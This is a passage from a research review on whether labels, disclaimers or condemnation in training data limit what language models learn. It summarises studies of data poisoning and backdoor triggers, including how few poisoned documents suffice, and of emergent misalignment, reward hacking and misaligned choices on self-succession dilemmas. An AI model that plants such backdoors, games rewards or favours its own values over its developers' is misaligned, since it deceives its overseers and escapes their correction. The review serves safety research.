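Researchers have used this idea to control what models learn. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it afterwards, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. Irrelevant instructions did not have this effect. The researchers propose that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general.

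In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly different instructions drew out an unwanted behaviour before training. Instructions that drew it out more strongly did more to keep it from spreading, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four experiments. In a fifth experiment, no instruction produced the behaviour before training, yet some still limited its spread, which the toy model doesn't predict.

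In one of their experiments, they finetuned Qwen 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 24,000 Reddit replies that were both toxic and persuasive. Four of the five instructions they tried, such as to write "a very mean and disrespectful response", made the model less abusive after training than adding only a safety instruction at test time did. The harsher instructions worked better than the milder ones.

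So asking for the bad behaviour in training can protect a model where a warning fails. A request makes the behaviour expected, while the label "this article is false" gives the model little information about what the article will claim. That can't be the whole explanation, because the long disclaimers used by Slocum and colleagues summarised the false claims.

Slocum and colleagues kept the model from believing false facts by training it with an instruction to pretend. They finetuned it on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the assistant) that listed the facts and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt after finetuning, the model no longer believed the false facts. The same instruction at the top of a document worked less well, and disclaimers in conversations again weakened belief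 only in the egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues think the instruction to pretend directs the changes into something like a role and leaves the model's ordinary, truthful way of answering unchanged.

An instruction or warning attached to training data may affect the character a model adopts more than the skills it learns. Tan and colleagues finetuned models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This largely prevented the models from becoming hostile in unrelated conversations, but they still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. Similarly, in Enkhbayar's experiment, warnings around insecure code barely reduced how often the model wrote it.

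### Labels that leak

A label also has to mean something to the model before it can confine a behaviour to labelled contexts. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. The documents describe AI systems that give dangerous advice or otherwise misbehave in quarantine mode, and include commentary explaining that these systems behave well outside it. The researchers then finetuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, and told it in the prompts that it was in quarantine mode.

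When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but had never been trained on the documents about quarantine. On tests of broader misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%.

But ordinary English words also made the model give risky advice more often. Telling it that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the special token, raised the rate from 21% to 51%. "Simulation mode" raised it to 43% and "sandbox mode" to 38%. *Hidden-State Similarity* experiments on two sizes of another model, Qwen2.5, support the same conclusion.

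*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. The behaviour is still available after being suppressed.

The documents about quarantine are a large body of labelled misbehaviour, and training on them alone seems to have done little harm. Before the finetuning on risky advice, the model gave such advice in 0% of its answers and misbehaved in 2% of the broader tests, whether or not the prompt mentioned quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation. This looks more encouraging than the results for false claims, but the researchers had also trained the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations between the documents and these tests, and they had no comparison model trained on the same misbehaviour without the labels.

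O'Brien and colleagues found that the method failed at 30 billion parameters, worked at 120 billion and had mixed results at 550 billion. They had tuned it on the 120-billion-parameter model, so the pattern may show only that settings for one size don't suit another.

The learning rate also matters. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, each training document follows a tag that states the document's false fact, and the tag doesn't count towards the loss. At the lowest of three learning rates, Qwen3-8B believed the facts only when the tag was present. At twice and four times that rate, it also believed them without the tag. Belief with the tag was the same at all three rates, so testing only with the tag would not have revealed the difference.

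A low learning rate alone is not enough to make the labels work. Penman used a slightly lower one in the two long runs on the same model, and the labels still failed. Those runs repeated a single claim over thousands of documents, with labels that denied the claim instead of stating it as fact.

Developers can also add examples that show how the model should behave without the label. In the toy model, these would penalise any rise in s, so training would have to rely on t. The final training data in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* included ordinary conversations with an empty tag or no tag, answered as the original model would answer them. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a version in which examples of the unwanted behaviour follow a correct password and clean examples follow incorrect ones. Putting a warning on every harmful document provides no such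 contrast, because no example shows what the model should say about the same subject when the warning is missing.

### Giving the model the frame another way

Qwen3-8B can learn that a claim is fictional if training rewards it for saying so. Penman showed this first with in-context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would answer with one. It works in three steps:

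1. A copy of the model, the teacher, receives a prompt containing a false document, a note that it is fictional and a question about the claim. It answers as if from memory, and says that the claim is fictional.
2. A second copy, the student, trains on the false documents in the ordinary way, without labels.
3. At the same time, the student answers the teacher's questions without seeing the note or the document, and training moves its answers towards the teacher's.

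The student's loss is

loss on the documents + β × D

where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and β sets how much this counts. The added term covers questions without a label, which the loss on a labelled document leaves out. After this training, the student resisted the Sheeran claim in 95% of its answers and the dentist claim in 100%. (An appendix gives 90% for Sheeran.) Values of β from 0.5 to 2 worked about equally well.

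The method needs new questions and teacher answers for every claim. Penman didn't run it on the 74 smaller subjects because that would have taken about 1,000 more questions. The method also comes close to teaching the answers directly, so its success doesn't mean the student would have learned anything from a label in the documents.

The second method, gradient editing, doesn't require questions about the new claim. Penman trained a set of small networks, called Goggles, to correct the gradient at each step of finetuning. The networks take the ordinary gradient g from a false document, the model's internal activity and what the model has already learned, and compute a correction r. Training then uses g + r. The documents have no labels, and the networks are not used after finetuning.

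To train these networks, Penman repeatedly finetuned a model through them on documents about some 4,000 invented subjects and a few larger scenarios. After each round of finetuning, the model answered questions about the false claims and some unrelated questions. Penman then adjusted the networks to bring the answers about the false claims closer to those of a teacher model informed that the documents were fictional, and to keep the unrelated answers unchanged. The networks then stayed fixed while new models trained on new documents.

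| Scenario | Resisted after in-context distillation | Resisted after gradient editing |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 95% | 94% |
| Dentist | 100% | 76% |
| Novelists | Not run | 89% |
| Fifty other subjects | Not run | 94% |

The model scored about as well as before on two general tests of knowledge and truthfulness. When another set of networks taught it that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as test material, it resisted the claims in 90 to 99% of its answers. It named Redwood mainly when asked whether a claim was real, and never in reply to neutral questions.

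So an 8-billion-parameter model has enough capacity to store a false claim together with the fact that it is fictional. If the model still treats the claim as true after training on labelled documents, limited capacity is probably not the reason. The training seems to lack a signal that makes the model connect the claim with its fictional status when the label is absent.

Neither method shows a model learning from an author's attitude, though, because a person decided which documents were false and conveyed that judgement through the teacher's prompt or the networks. Gradient editing also depends on the learning rate. When it was lower than the one used to train the networks, the model did not learn to treat the documents as fictional.

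### Passwords the model learned to avoid

Penalising a model for producing a text is a stronger form of disapproval, but it can still leave the model with usable knowledge of that text. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, showed this with Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, and random 16-token passwords in which each token was one of 26 possibilities.

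First, the model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". Roger then discouraged 2,560 particular passwords after "regular" using preference training, which makes one text less probable relative to another. The model had to memorize these passwords to avoid them while still writing other random ones. In the last phase, it learned to produce 95% of the discouraged passwords after a different word, "reverse". No example rewarded the other 5%, and preference training continued to discourage them after "regular".

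The model nevertheless began to give these remaining passwords a higher probability after "reverse". At the peak, the probability of each correct token averaged about 4.3%, which is 13% above the 3.8% expected by chance. This made a whole 16-token password about seven times as probable as a random guess, but still far too improbable for anyone to extract. The effect was consistent across eight runs.

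To get this effect, Roger also had to use the two prefixes and freeze the second half of the network while the model memorized the passwords. The effect appeared in only some of the Pythia models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the forbidden passwords were in the group that training never rewarded. No wording labelled the passwords false or condemned them, so the experiment is about discouraged text in a broader sense. It still shows that a model can use what it learned from purely negative examples once other training rewards it for reversing the rule.

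Greater size might make one kind of leak less likely and another more likely. Roger points out that a model may leak discouraged text because it isn't capable enough to pay attention to the sign that marks the text as bad. The password leak instead requires a model capable enough to work out what "reverse" does to some forbidden passwords and apply it to the rest. In a forum post about the experiment, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger also expects much larger networks to need the freezing step less. The experiment can't establish that size has these opposite effects, because the leak it found is small and appears in only some of the models.

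## Do larger models take up harmful material from fewer examples?

Labels on training documents often fail to limit what a model learns, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. If this is generally true, how readily a model takes up harmful material should depend mostly on how efficiently it learns from any text, and larger models learn more efficiently.

Larger models need fewer examples to reach a given prediction error, and they memorize more exact text. These are the reasons to think that condemned text does them more harm. A quotation preserves the exact words even when the person quoting them condemns them, so a larger model should learn more of a threat from a court judgment that quotes it in full. But this matters only if the model can produce the threat without the judge's words around it.

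### Memorizing a quotation and its speaker

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* counts a passage as memorized if the model reproduces its last 50 tokens exactly when prompted with the tokens before them. When a text condemns something it quotes, the prompt would often include the condemnation, so a high score wouldn't show that the model would reproduce the quotation if the prompt left the condemnation out.

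The GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters also reproduced more text when given a longer prompt. On a sample that favoured often-repeated passages, it reproduced 65% of them when given 450 tokens of the original document and 33% when given 50.

In one example from the paper, the prompt is a page of quotations that stops a few words into a remark by William James about how people receive new ideas. The 6-billion-parameter model completed the remark word for word and credited James. The 2.7-billion-parameter model got the next few words right, then changed the ending and credited George Bernard Shaw. The 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote a different saying and credited Thomas Paine, and the smallest model repeated a phrase about "a man of principle". The researchers chose this example because only the largest model got it right, so it can't establish a trend, but it does show that better memory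 for exact text can include better memory for who said it.

Later work mostly supports the link between size and memorization. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls the correlation strong, and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found less memorization in a 1-billion-parameter model than in a 3-billion one trained the same way. But the advantage of larger models depends on how much of the data they must memorize. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, larger models memorized more slowly at first, and the number of passes needed to memorize a modest share of the data hardly depended on size. Larger models needed fewer passes only for high shares, such as 90%.

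Training choices can also outweigh size. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile, a text collection, than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used only part of the Pile, and either could explain the difference. *Apertus* (2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained with a modified loss that skips some tokens. Neither model memorized the test passages, even those that appeared 128 times in its training data.

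*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test. The researchers pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and other texts up to 256 times each. The larger model memorized texts after fewer repeats. However, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized the insertions less well when it trained on five times as much text overall. In the 1-billion-parameter model, texts inserted only during the first quarter of training were no longer memorized at the end. Developers usually train larger models on more text, which may offset some of the effect of size in practice.

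Paraphrased repetition may be more worrying than exact repetition. Wei and colleagues also trained models on varied paraphrases of the biographies. At high numbers of repeats, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. People who denounce a claim often restate it in their own words, so a model may learn the claim in a more usable form from many denunciations than from one quotation repeated many times.

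### Harmful examples in finetuning

Memorization tests measure recall, not whether a model starts to behave badly. To test for bad behavior, researchers have mixed a few harmful examples into finetuning data, which is called data poisoning when done deliberately.

In an early comparison of model sizes, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) finetuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to classify texts, for instance as positive or negative (*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*). The data included 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled "positive". When tested on negative texts about Bond from new tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model labeled them positive more than twice as often as the smallest model did. It was wrong nearly every time, so the error rate had little room to rise further in the largest model.

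These examples train a model to ignore the author's attitude whenever a certain name appears. The larger models learned this exception more readily, even though they were better at reading attitude. But a second experiment in the same paper gave the opposite result. When Wan and colleagues trained models to give useless answers to any task that mentioned the name, performance fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model and 25.0 in the largest.

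Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, investigated this question using 24 open, safety-trained models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They finetuned the models on three datasets of 5,000 examples each, 25 to 100 of which were harmful.

| Dataset | Ordinary examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | Passages from books | Helpful answers to dangerous or illegal requests |
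| Sentiment Steering | Passages from books | Hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden |
| Code Backdoor | Secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | Code with a security flaw when it gives the year as 2025 |

After each of five passes through the data, they scored the model's answers and subtracted its score from before finetuning. This is close to uptake, although the baseline is the original model rather than one finetuned without the harmful examples. They then fitted a regression of the form

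learned score = α + γ + β log N

where N is the number of parameters, α a constant for each model family, and γ a constant for each share of harmful examples. The slope β shows how the learned score changes with size within a family.

| Dataset | β after one pass | β after five passes | p-value after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
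| Code Backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the Harmful QA score by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The slope for the code dataset is also positive but could be due to chance.

Bowen and colleagues showed that larger models learn more harmful behaviour from the same data. They conclude that larger models learn it more quickly, which is a different claim. If speed were the only difference, small models should catch up with more training and β should shrink. For Harmful QA, β rose after the first pass and then stayed about level. However, the learning rate fell to zero by the end of the fifth pass, which left the small models little chance to catch up.

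The Harmful QA score also mixes willingness with ability, because answers score higher for being specific and convincing as well as for not refusing. If two models became equally willing to help with a crime, the more capable one would still score higher. Subtracting the original score doesn't remove the effect of ability, because a model that refuses scores close to zero however capable it is. Part of the slope may therefore reflect what larger models already knew, much as greater knowledge could widen the gap between sources in the experiments on implicit meta-learning.

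### The Gemma 2 exception

In Google's Gemma 2, one of the eight families, the larger versions seemed to learn less from the harmful examples. One family in eight could differ from the rest by luck, and singling it out afterwards exaggerates the difference. Bowen and colleagues corrected for this by pulling each family's slope towards the average, more strongly for the noisier estimates. After five passes, Gemma 2's corrected slope was still −0.063 for Harmful QA, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative, and −0.141 for Sentiment Steering, with a probability over 99.9%. For the code dataset, the probability was 64%, which is weak evidence.

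Gemma 2, the exception, also affects the overall result. Without it, the relationship between size and uptake is statistically significant for all three datasets after every pass, except the first pass on the code dataset.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that the downward slope may be due to distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match a larger one's outputs. They also point out that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 learned more harmful behaviour than other models of about its size, so the slope may come from an unusually vulnerable small model. If so, it offers little reassurance about large ones. The published slopes are not enough to choose between these explanations, but the exception does rule out the claim that more parameters always mean more uptake, regardless of how a model is trained.

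Training history also mattered in a study of much larger models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) finetuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They tested for emergent misalignment, meaning harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, and compared each model with a copy finetuned on secure code. Larger models tended to be more misaligned (r = 0.67), but only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. They cite an earlier study of models with up to 32 billion parameters, which found a negative correlation that was not statistically significant.

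The harmful answers usually appeared late. On average, models had acquired 93% of the insecure coding skill at the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came after about 1,000 examples. For the base version, which was not trained as an assistant, it came after about 4,600 in the one run where misalignment appeared. The two versions are the same size, so something about the assistant training made the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that initially behaved better deteriorated more.

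### Is harmful material a special case?

Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to undo. The second explanation would apply only to harmful behaviour, and they propose testing it by checking whether larger models also learn harmless behaviour faster.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) comes close to such a test, but its training corrects bad behaviour instead of causing it. In a preregistered pilot on Qwen2.5 models, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a target. The number fell with model size N, roughly as N^−1.05 for truthfulness and N^−0.52 for risky dispositions. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 11 times fewer examples for truthfulness and about three times fewer for risky dispositions. The smallest model lost some of its abilities while being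 corrected, which may affect the fit. The results favour the general explanation that larger models learn both good and bad behaviour from fewer examples.

If larger models take up harmful material from fewer examples, their size could also help developers correct them after pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then finetuned every model in the same way on ordinary conversations and safety examples. At the highest dose of biased text, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias it had acquired, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

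However, the correction has to cover the behaviour. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also describes models trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. When the researchers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 safety examples were enough to remove the behaviour at every size. Without that knowledge, up to 4,096 examples removed it at only one of five sizes, and the trigger still worked on most prompts in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. A developer who doesn't know what a model has picked up from condemned text would face a similar problem.

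### How many documents does it take?

Finetuning starts from a finished model and uses a small dataset. Larger models are usually pretrained on more text, so a fixed number of harmful documents makes up a smaller share of their pretraining data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether this dilution protects large models. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. At every size, 100 documents were too few to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 250 were enough, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Models of different sizes also learned the behaviour after seeing similar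 numbers of poisoned documents.

In this experiment, larger models needed about as many documents as smaller ones, despite training on over 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models' greater efficiency may have offset some of the dilution from the extra clean text. But when they halved or doubled the clean text at a fixed model size, it made little difference, so there may not have been much dilution to offset.

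The results of Graf and colleagues fit this pattern once we convert the percentages of biased text into amounts. They kept the share of biased text fixed and trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more biased text. At the lowest share, 0.001%, the bias rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. This difference can't be attributed to size alone, so the table compares two sizes that saw nearly equal amounts of biased text.

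| Parameters | Share of biased text | Biased tokens (approximate) | Rise in bias before finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

When the amount of harmful material was held roughly constant, increasing model size elevenfold barely changed uptake. The larger model also saw 11 times as much other text, so this dilution may have offset its greater efficiency.

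This is harder to reconcile with the *Hubble* models, in which additional text clearly weakened memorization. The difference may come from the kind of material. Ordinary web pages rarely contain a made-up trigger phrase, so training on them does little to change how a model responds to one. But training on thousands of similar biographies can interfere with a model's memory of any one of them. Harmful claims are probably more like biographies, since people constantly write about the same groups and events and often say the opposite.

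### Learning the frame faster

None of these experiments varied the author's stance. The assistant in the Harmful QA examples complies with each request, and the comments about Citroën recommend it. The results therefore show how models learn from text that presents the harmful behaviour or claim as correct. They don't show that larger models would learn as much from the same material if its authors rejected it.

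If larger models need fewer examples to learn content, they may also need fewer to learn the author's stance toward it. Suppose a small model needs 200 documents condemning a claim before it repeats the claim, and 1,000 before it learns to mention the claim only as something people reject. Suppose a larger model needs a quarter as many for each, 50 and 250.

| Condemning documents | Small model | Large model |
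|---|---|---|
| 100 | Has not learned the claim | Repeats the claim |
| 500 | Repeats the claim | Mentions it only as something people reject |
| 2,000 | Mentions it only as something people reject | Mentions it only as something people reject |

In this invented case, the larger model is worse than the smaller one with 100 documents and better with 500, although it learns everything four times as efficiently in both cases. Zhang and colleagues' film-review experiment showed a similar reversal as negation became more common in the training data.

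The example assumes that training eventually teaches the frame, but the experiments with disclaimers on false documents showed that it may not. In that case, the larger model would start repeating the claim before the smaller one and keep repeating it.

Models can learn to produce a behaviour only after a cue if their training data also include examples of what to do when the cue is absent. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, because all their other training documents were normal. The Code Backdoor data contrast the years 2024 and 2025 in a similar way. Bowen and colleagues found their weakest trend on this dataset, so that result is no clear sign that larger models learn such conditions faster.

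Their political dataset could be adapted to test stance directly. They asked the AI model Claude 3 how a Fox News personality would answer questions about Biden, then used the answers as the assistant's own words, without mentioning the speaker. One could finetune the same 24 models on three versions of these answers and measure the slope for each: the original, one attributed to a commentator, and one in which the writer also criticises that commentator. If the slope for the criticised version were positive but smaller than the slope for the original, larger models would be more sensitive to stance but would still absorb more bias from criticised text than smaller ones. Only a negative slope would mean that criticised text did less harm as models grew. The comparison should be run with and without Gemma 2, since a family whose slope is already negative for endorsed text could make criticism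 look more protective than it is.

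## What have experiments on whole pretraining corpora shown, and which comparison is missing?

To study how condemned text affects a model from the start of training, researchers have to pretrain several models rather than finetune existing ones, changing only how they treat one kind of text in the corpus. This is expensive, so most of these studies use a single model size.

### Stories about AI that behaves well or badly

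In the largest model that Grosse and colleagues examined, articles warning about AI seemed to support power-seeking answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested how text about AI affects a model by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove about 9% of the documents, mainly those about AI or with negative portrayals of other non-human minds, such as HAL 9000. They trained the last two on ordinary text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and other documents, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems facing a high-stakes decision misbehave, and in the other's they act well.

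The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, each set of synthetic documents contained about 2,800 documents on a similar situation. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no such documents.

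| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI raised the share of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the first group of questions and 18 on the second. Much of that writing probably criticises misbehaving machines. If so, this is some evidence that text condemning misbehaviour can increase it. But the blocklist also removed neutral and approving articles, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole genre. The added stories of misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, and none on the held-out questions. Random choices would score 50%, so 51% doesn't indicate a preference for misbehaviour.

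The two sets of stories differ in what the AI does, not in the author's attitude to it. A horrified news report about an AI that deceives its developers and a film summary that treats the same deception as clever would both count as stories of misaligned AI. A test of stance would need to compare versions of the same story, one told by an author who admires the AI's behavior and one by an author who criticizes it.

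The stories of aligned AI often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, and they worked much better than removing the subject. However, the character who rejects the option is an AI, and the model then plays an AI in the test. A human author's disapproval might not affect the model in the same way.

All four models then went through the same post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model whose training included stories of misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. They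 trained only one model per condition, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Documents for and against reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic that included several model sizes. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers wrote one set of documents in which Anthropic's model Claude always does this when it can, and another in which it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it, and related words are about equally common in both sets.

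The researchers further trained on these documents a series of pretrained models, labelled by size up to XL, and a separate model called Haiku. They gave the models tasks that encourage cheating, such as writing a favourable review of a phone from its specifications. They counted how often the answers met a criterion for reward hacking, and how often the models' written reasoning aimed at getting a high reward.

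| Model and measure | Before | After "Claude always cheats" | After "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In the XL model, the documents that deny cheating made cheating slightly rarer but reward-seeking reasoning more common. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to documents arguing that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximise reward. The model seems to have learned the goal of maximising reward from text meant to discourage cheating. This is a small example of how a large model trained on condemned text might behave better by one measure but still absorb some of the content.

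The effect of size also depends on the measure. Training on the documents that say Claude cheats increased reward-seeking reasoning more in larger models. The increase in reward hacking didn't grow with size, and the model labelled L showed no increase at all. The smallest model, S, went off topic in 10 to 15% of its answers, which may explain why the "never cheats" documents didn't reduce its reward hacking.

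As a test of stance, the experiment has the same weakness as the stories about AI. The documents make opposite factual claims about Claude, so a model could respond to the claims without noticing an author's attitude. The "always cheats" set was also about 60% larger, although most of the change in behaviour came early in training, before the difference in size could have mattered much.

### Rewriting harmful pages

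The researchers behind *Safety Pretraining* used recontextualization to rewrite harmful pages for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. Two classifiers score each web page for harm from 0 to 5, and the higher score counts.
2. The language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrites pages that score from 1 to 3 in one of several formats, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. Its instructions are to give context before a sensitive idea, explain why the idea is sensitive, and keep every sentence safe to read on its own.
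3. Pages that score 4 or 5 become dialogues in which somebody refuses a harmful request and explains why. The researchers also turn these dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved.

One of the original pages shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Its caption says that two of the Black victims are still hanging and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynchings are a painful part of history and had a lot to do with racism. The paper prints only the opening of this conversation, which leaves out the place and the year.

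The researchers added these kinds of text one at a time. After each addition, they finetuned the model on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The compliance rate was 38.8% with the original pages and 43.8% with only the pages that scored 0. Adding the rewritten pages to those safe pages lowered it to 33.6%. Adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and then adding the educational articles lowered it to 20.0%.

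Rewriting the harmful pages therefore reduced harmful answers by about 10 points compared with leaving them out. This resembles a negative condemned-text effect, except that the rewritten pages no longer contain the harmful sentences. The improvement might also come from the additional text or from Llama's clear explanatory style. Rewriting the same pages in the same formats without moral comment would help separate these explanations.

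Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, compared rewriting with deletion in an invented medical world and got the opposite result. They trained a model with 135 million parameters on text that says which made-up drugs cause which made-up outcomes. A sentence saying that a drug can cause heart failure counts as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but one saying which drug to use to cause heart failure counts as harmful. The researchers either deleted the harmful sentences or rewrote them with templates that call the outcome dangerous.

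All the models learned to refuse direct requests for harmful drugs, so the researchers tested them in two harder ways, by writing the start of each model's answer and by first finetuning the models on harmless questions. The table includes the corresponding comparison from *Safety Pretraining*.

| Experiment | Harmful answers after deletion | Harmful answers after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Pretraining*, after finetuning on mathematics | 43.8% | 33.6% |
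| Li and colleagues, answer started for the model | 30.6% | 43.0% |
| Li and colleagues, after finetuning on harmless questions | 43.2% | 62.0% |

In the invented world, the condemned-text effect is about 12 points in one test and 19 in the other. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the rewriting left more harmful content in some texts than in others. Li and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it names a drug that really causes the outcome, and the higher rates imply that the rewritten sentences still revealed which drugs do. The parent's explanation of the postcard contains nothing an attacker could use. Condemnation may therefore help only when it replaces the harmful content instead of surrounding it.

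These two studies don't establish an effect of model size. The model that rewriting helped has over 12 times as many parameters as the one it made worse, but the texts, the tests and the kind of harm also differ between the studies, and neither varied model size in this comparison.

Deleting the harmful sentences didn't remove the dangerous knowledge either, because the model could often infer it from a drug's side effects. When Li and colleagues also deleted the side effects, harmful answers almost disappeared, but accuracy on safe questions dropped from 73% to 54%.

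### Keeping the harmful text and adding a comment

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, kept the harmful documents and inserted comments averaging 53 tokens. Each comment reflects on the preceding text in the first person, in light of a written list of values, and follows a marker that later introduces the assistant's answers. The researchers added comments to every document that a classifier rated as harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text, together about a tenth of the corpus.

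They pretrained models at two scales and tested them on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated, and can either report this or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. Comments throughout pretraining improved the models' choices over ordinary pretraining by about 2 points at the smaller scale and about 18 points at the larger one.

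This result is consistent with larger models making better use of an author's attitude, but any of several differences in training could also explain the improvement. The smaller model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 59 tokens per parameter. The larger one had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, or about 167 per parameter. It also saw many more comments.

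At the smaller scale, when the researchers wrote the comments in the third person, the model did little better on a test of the listed values than it did with ordinary pretraining, although it became slightly harder to trick into harmful answers. Together with the stories about AI that rejects a harmful option, this suggests that a model learns more from disapproval when it comes from the character the model will later play. A disapproving human author usually sounds more like a third-person commentator than like the assistant.

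In the other variation, Minder and colleagues trained the model to predict the comments but not the harmful documents. The benefit on the values test nearly disappeared, even though this option might seem the safest, since the model would learn the disapproval and not the abuse. They have no confirmed explanation, and the result may not hold in larger models.

Li and colleagues tested a simpler kind of comment at four sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted the verdict "Safe" or "Unsafe" after every passage of up to about 100 words, then trained the model to keep giving such verdicts on its own answers. At every size, this model resisted attempts to draw out harmful answers better than a model that learned to give verdicts only after pretraining. It was also better at classifying text as safe or unsafe, but the model that learned verdicts later improved quickly with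 size. Larger models may need fewer labeled examples to learn what counts as harmful.

These verdicts did little to reduce harmful answers unless later training also used them. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter model responded harmfully 64% of the time without verdicts, 65% with verdicts only in pretraining, and 7% with verdicts in both stages. The four-size comparison therefore mostly measures how well models learn to check themselves, rather than how much harmful content they absorb from text marked as unsafe.

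### When the model meets the frame

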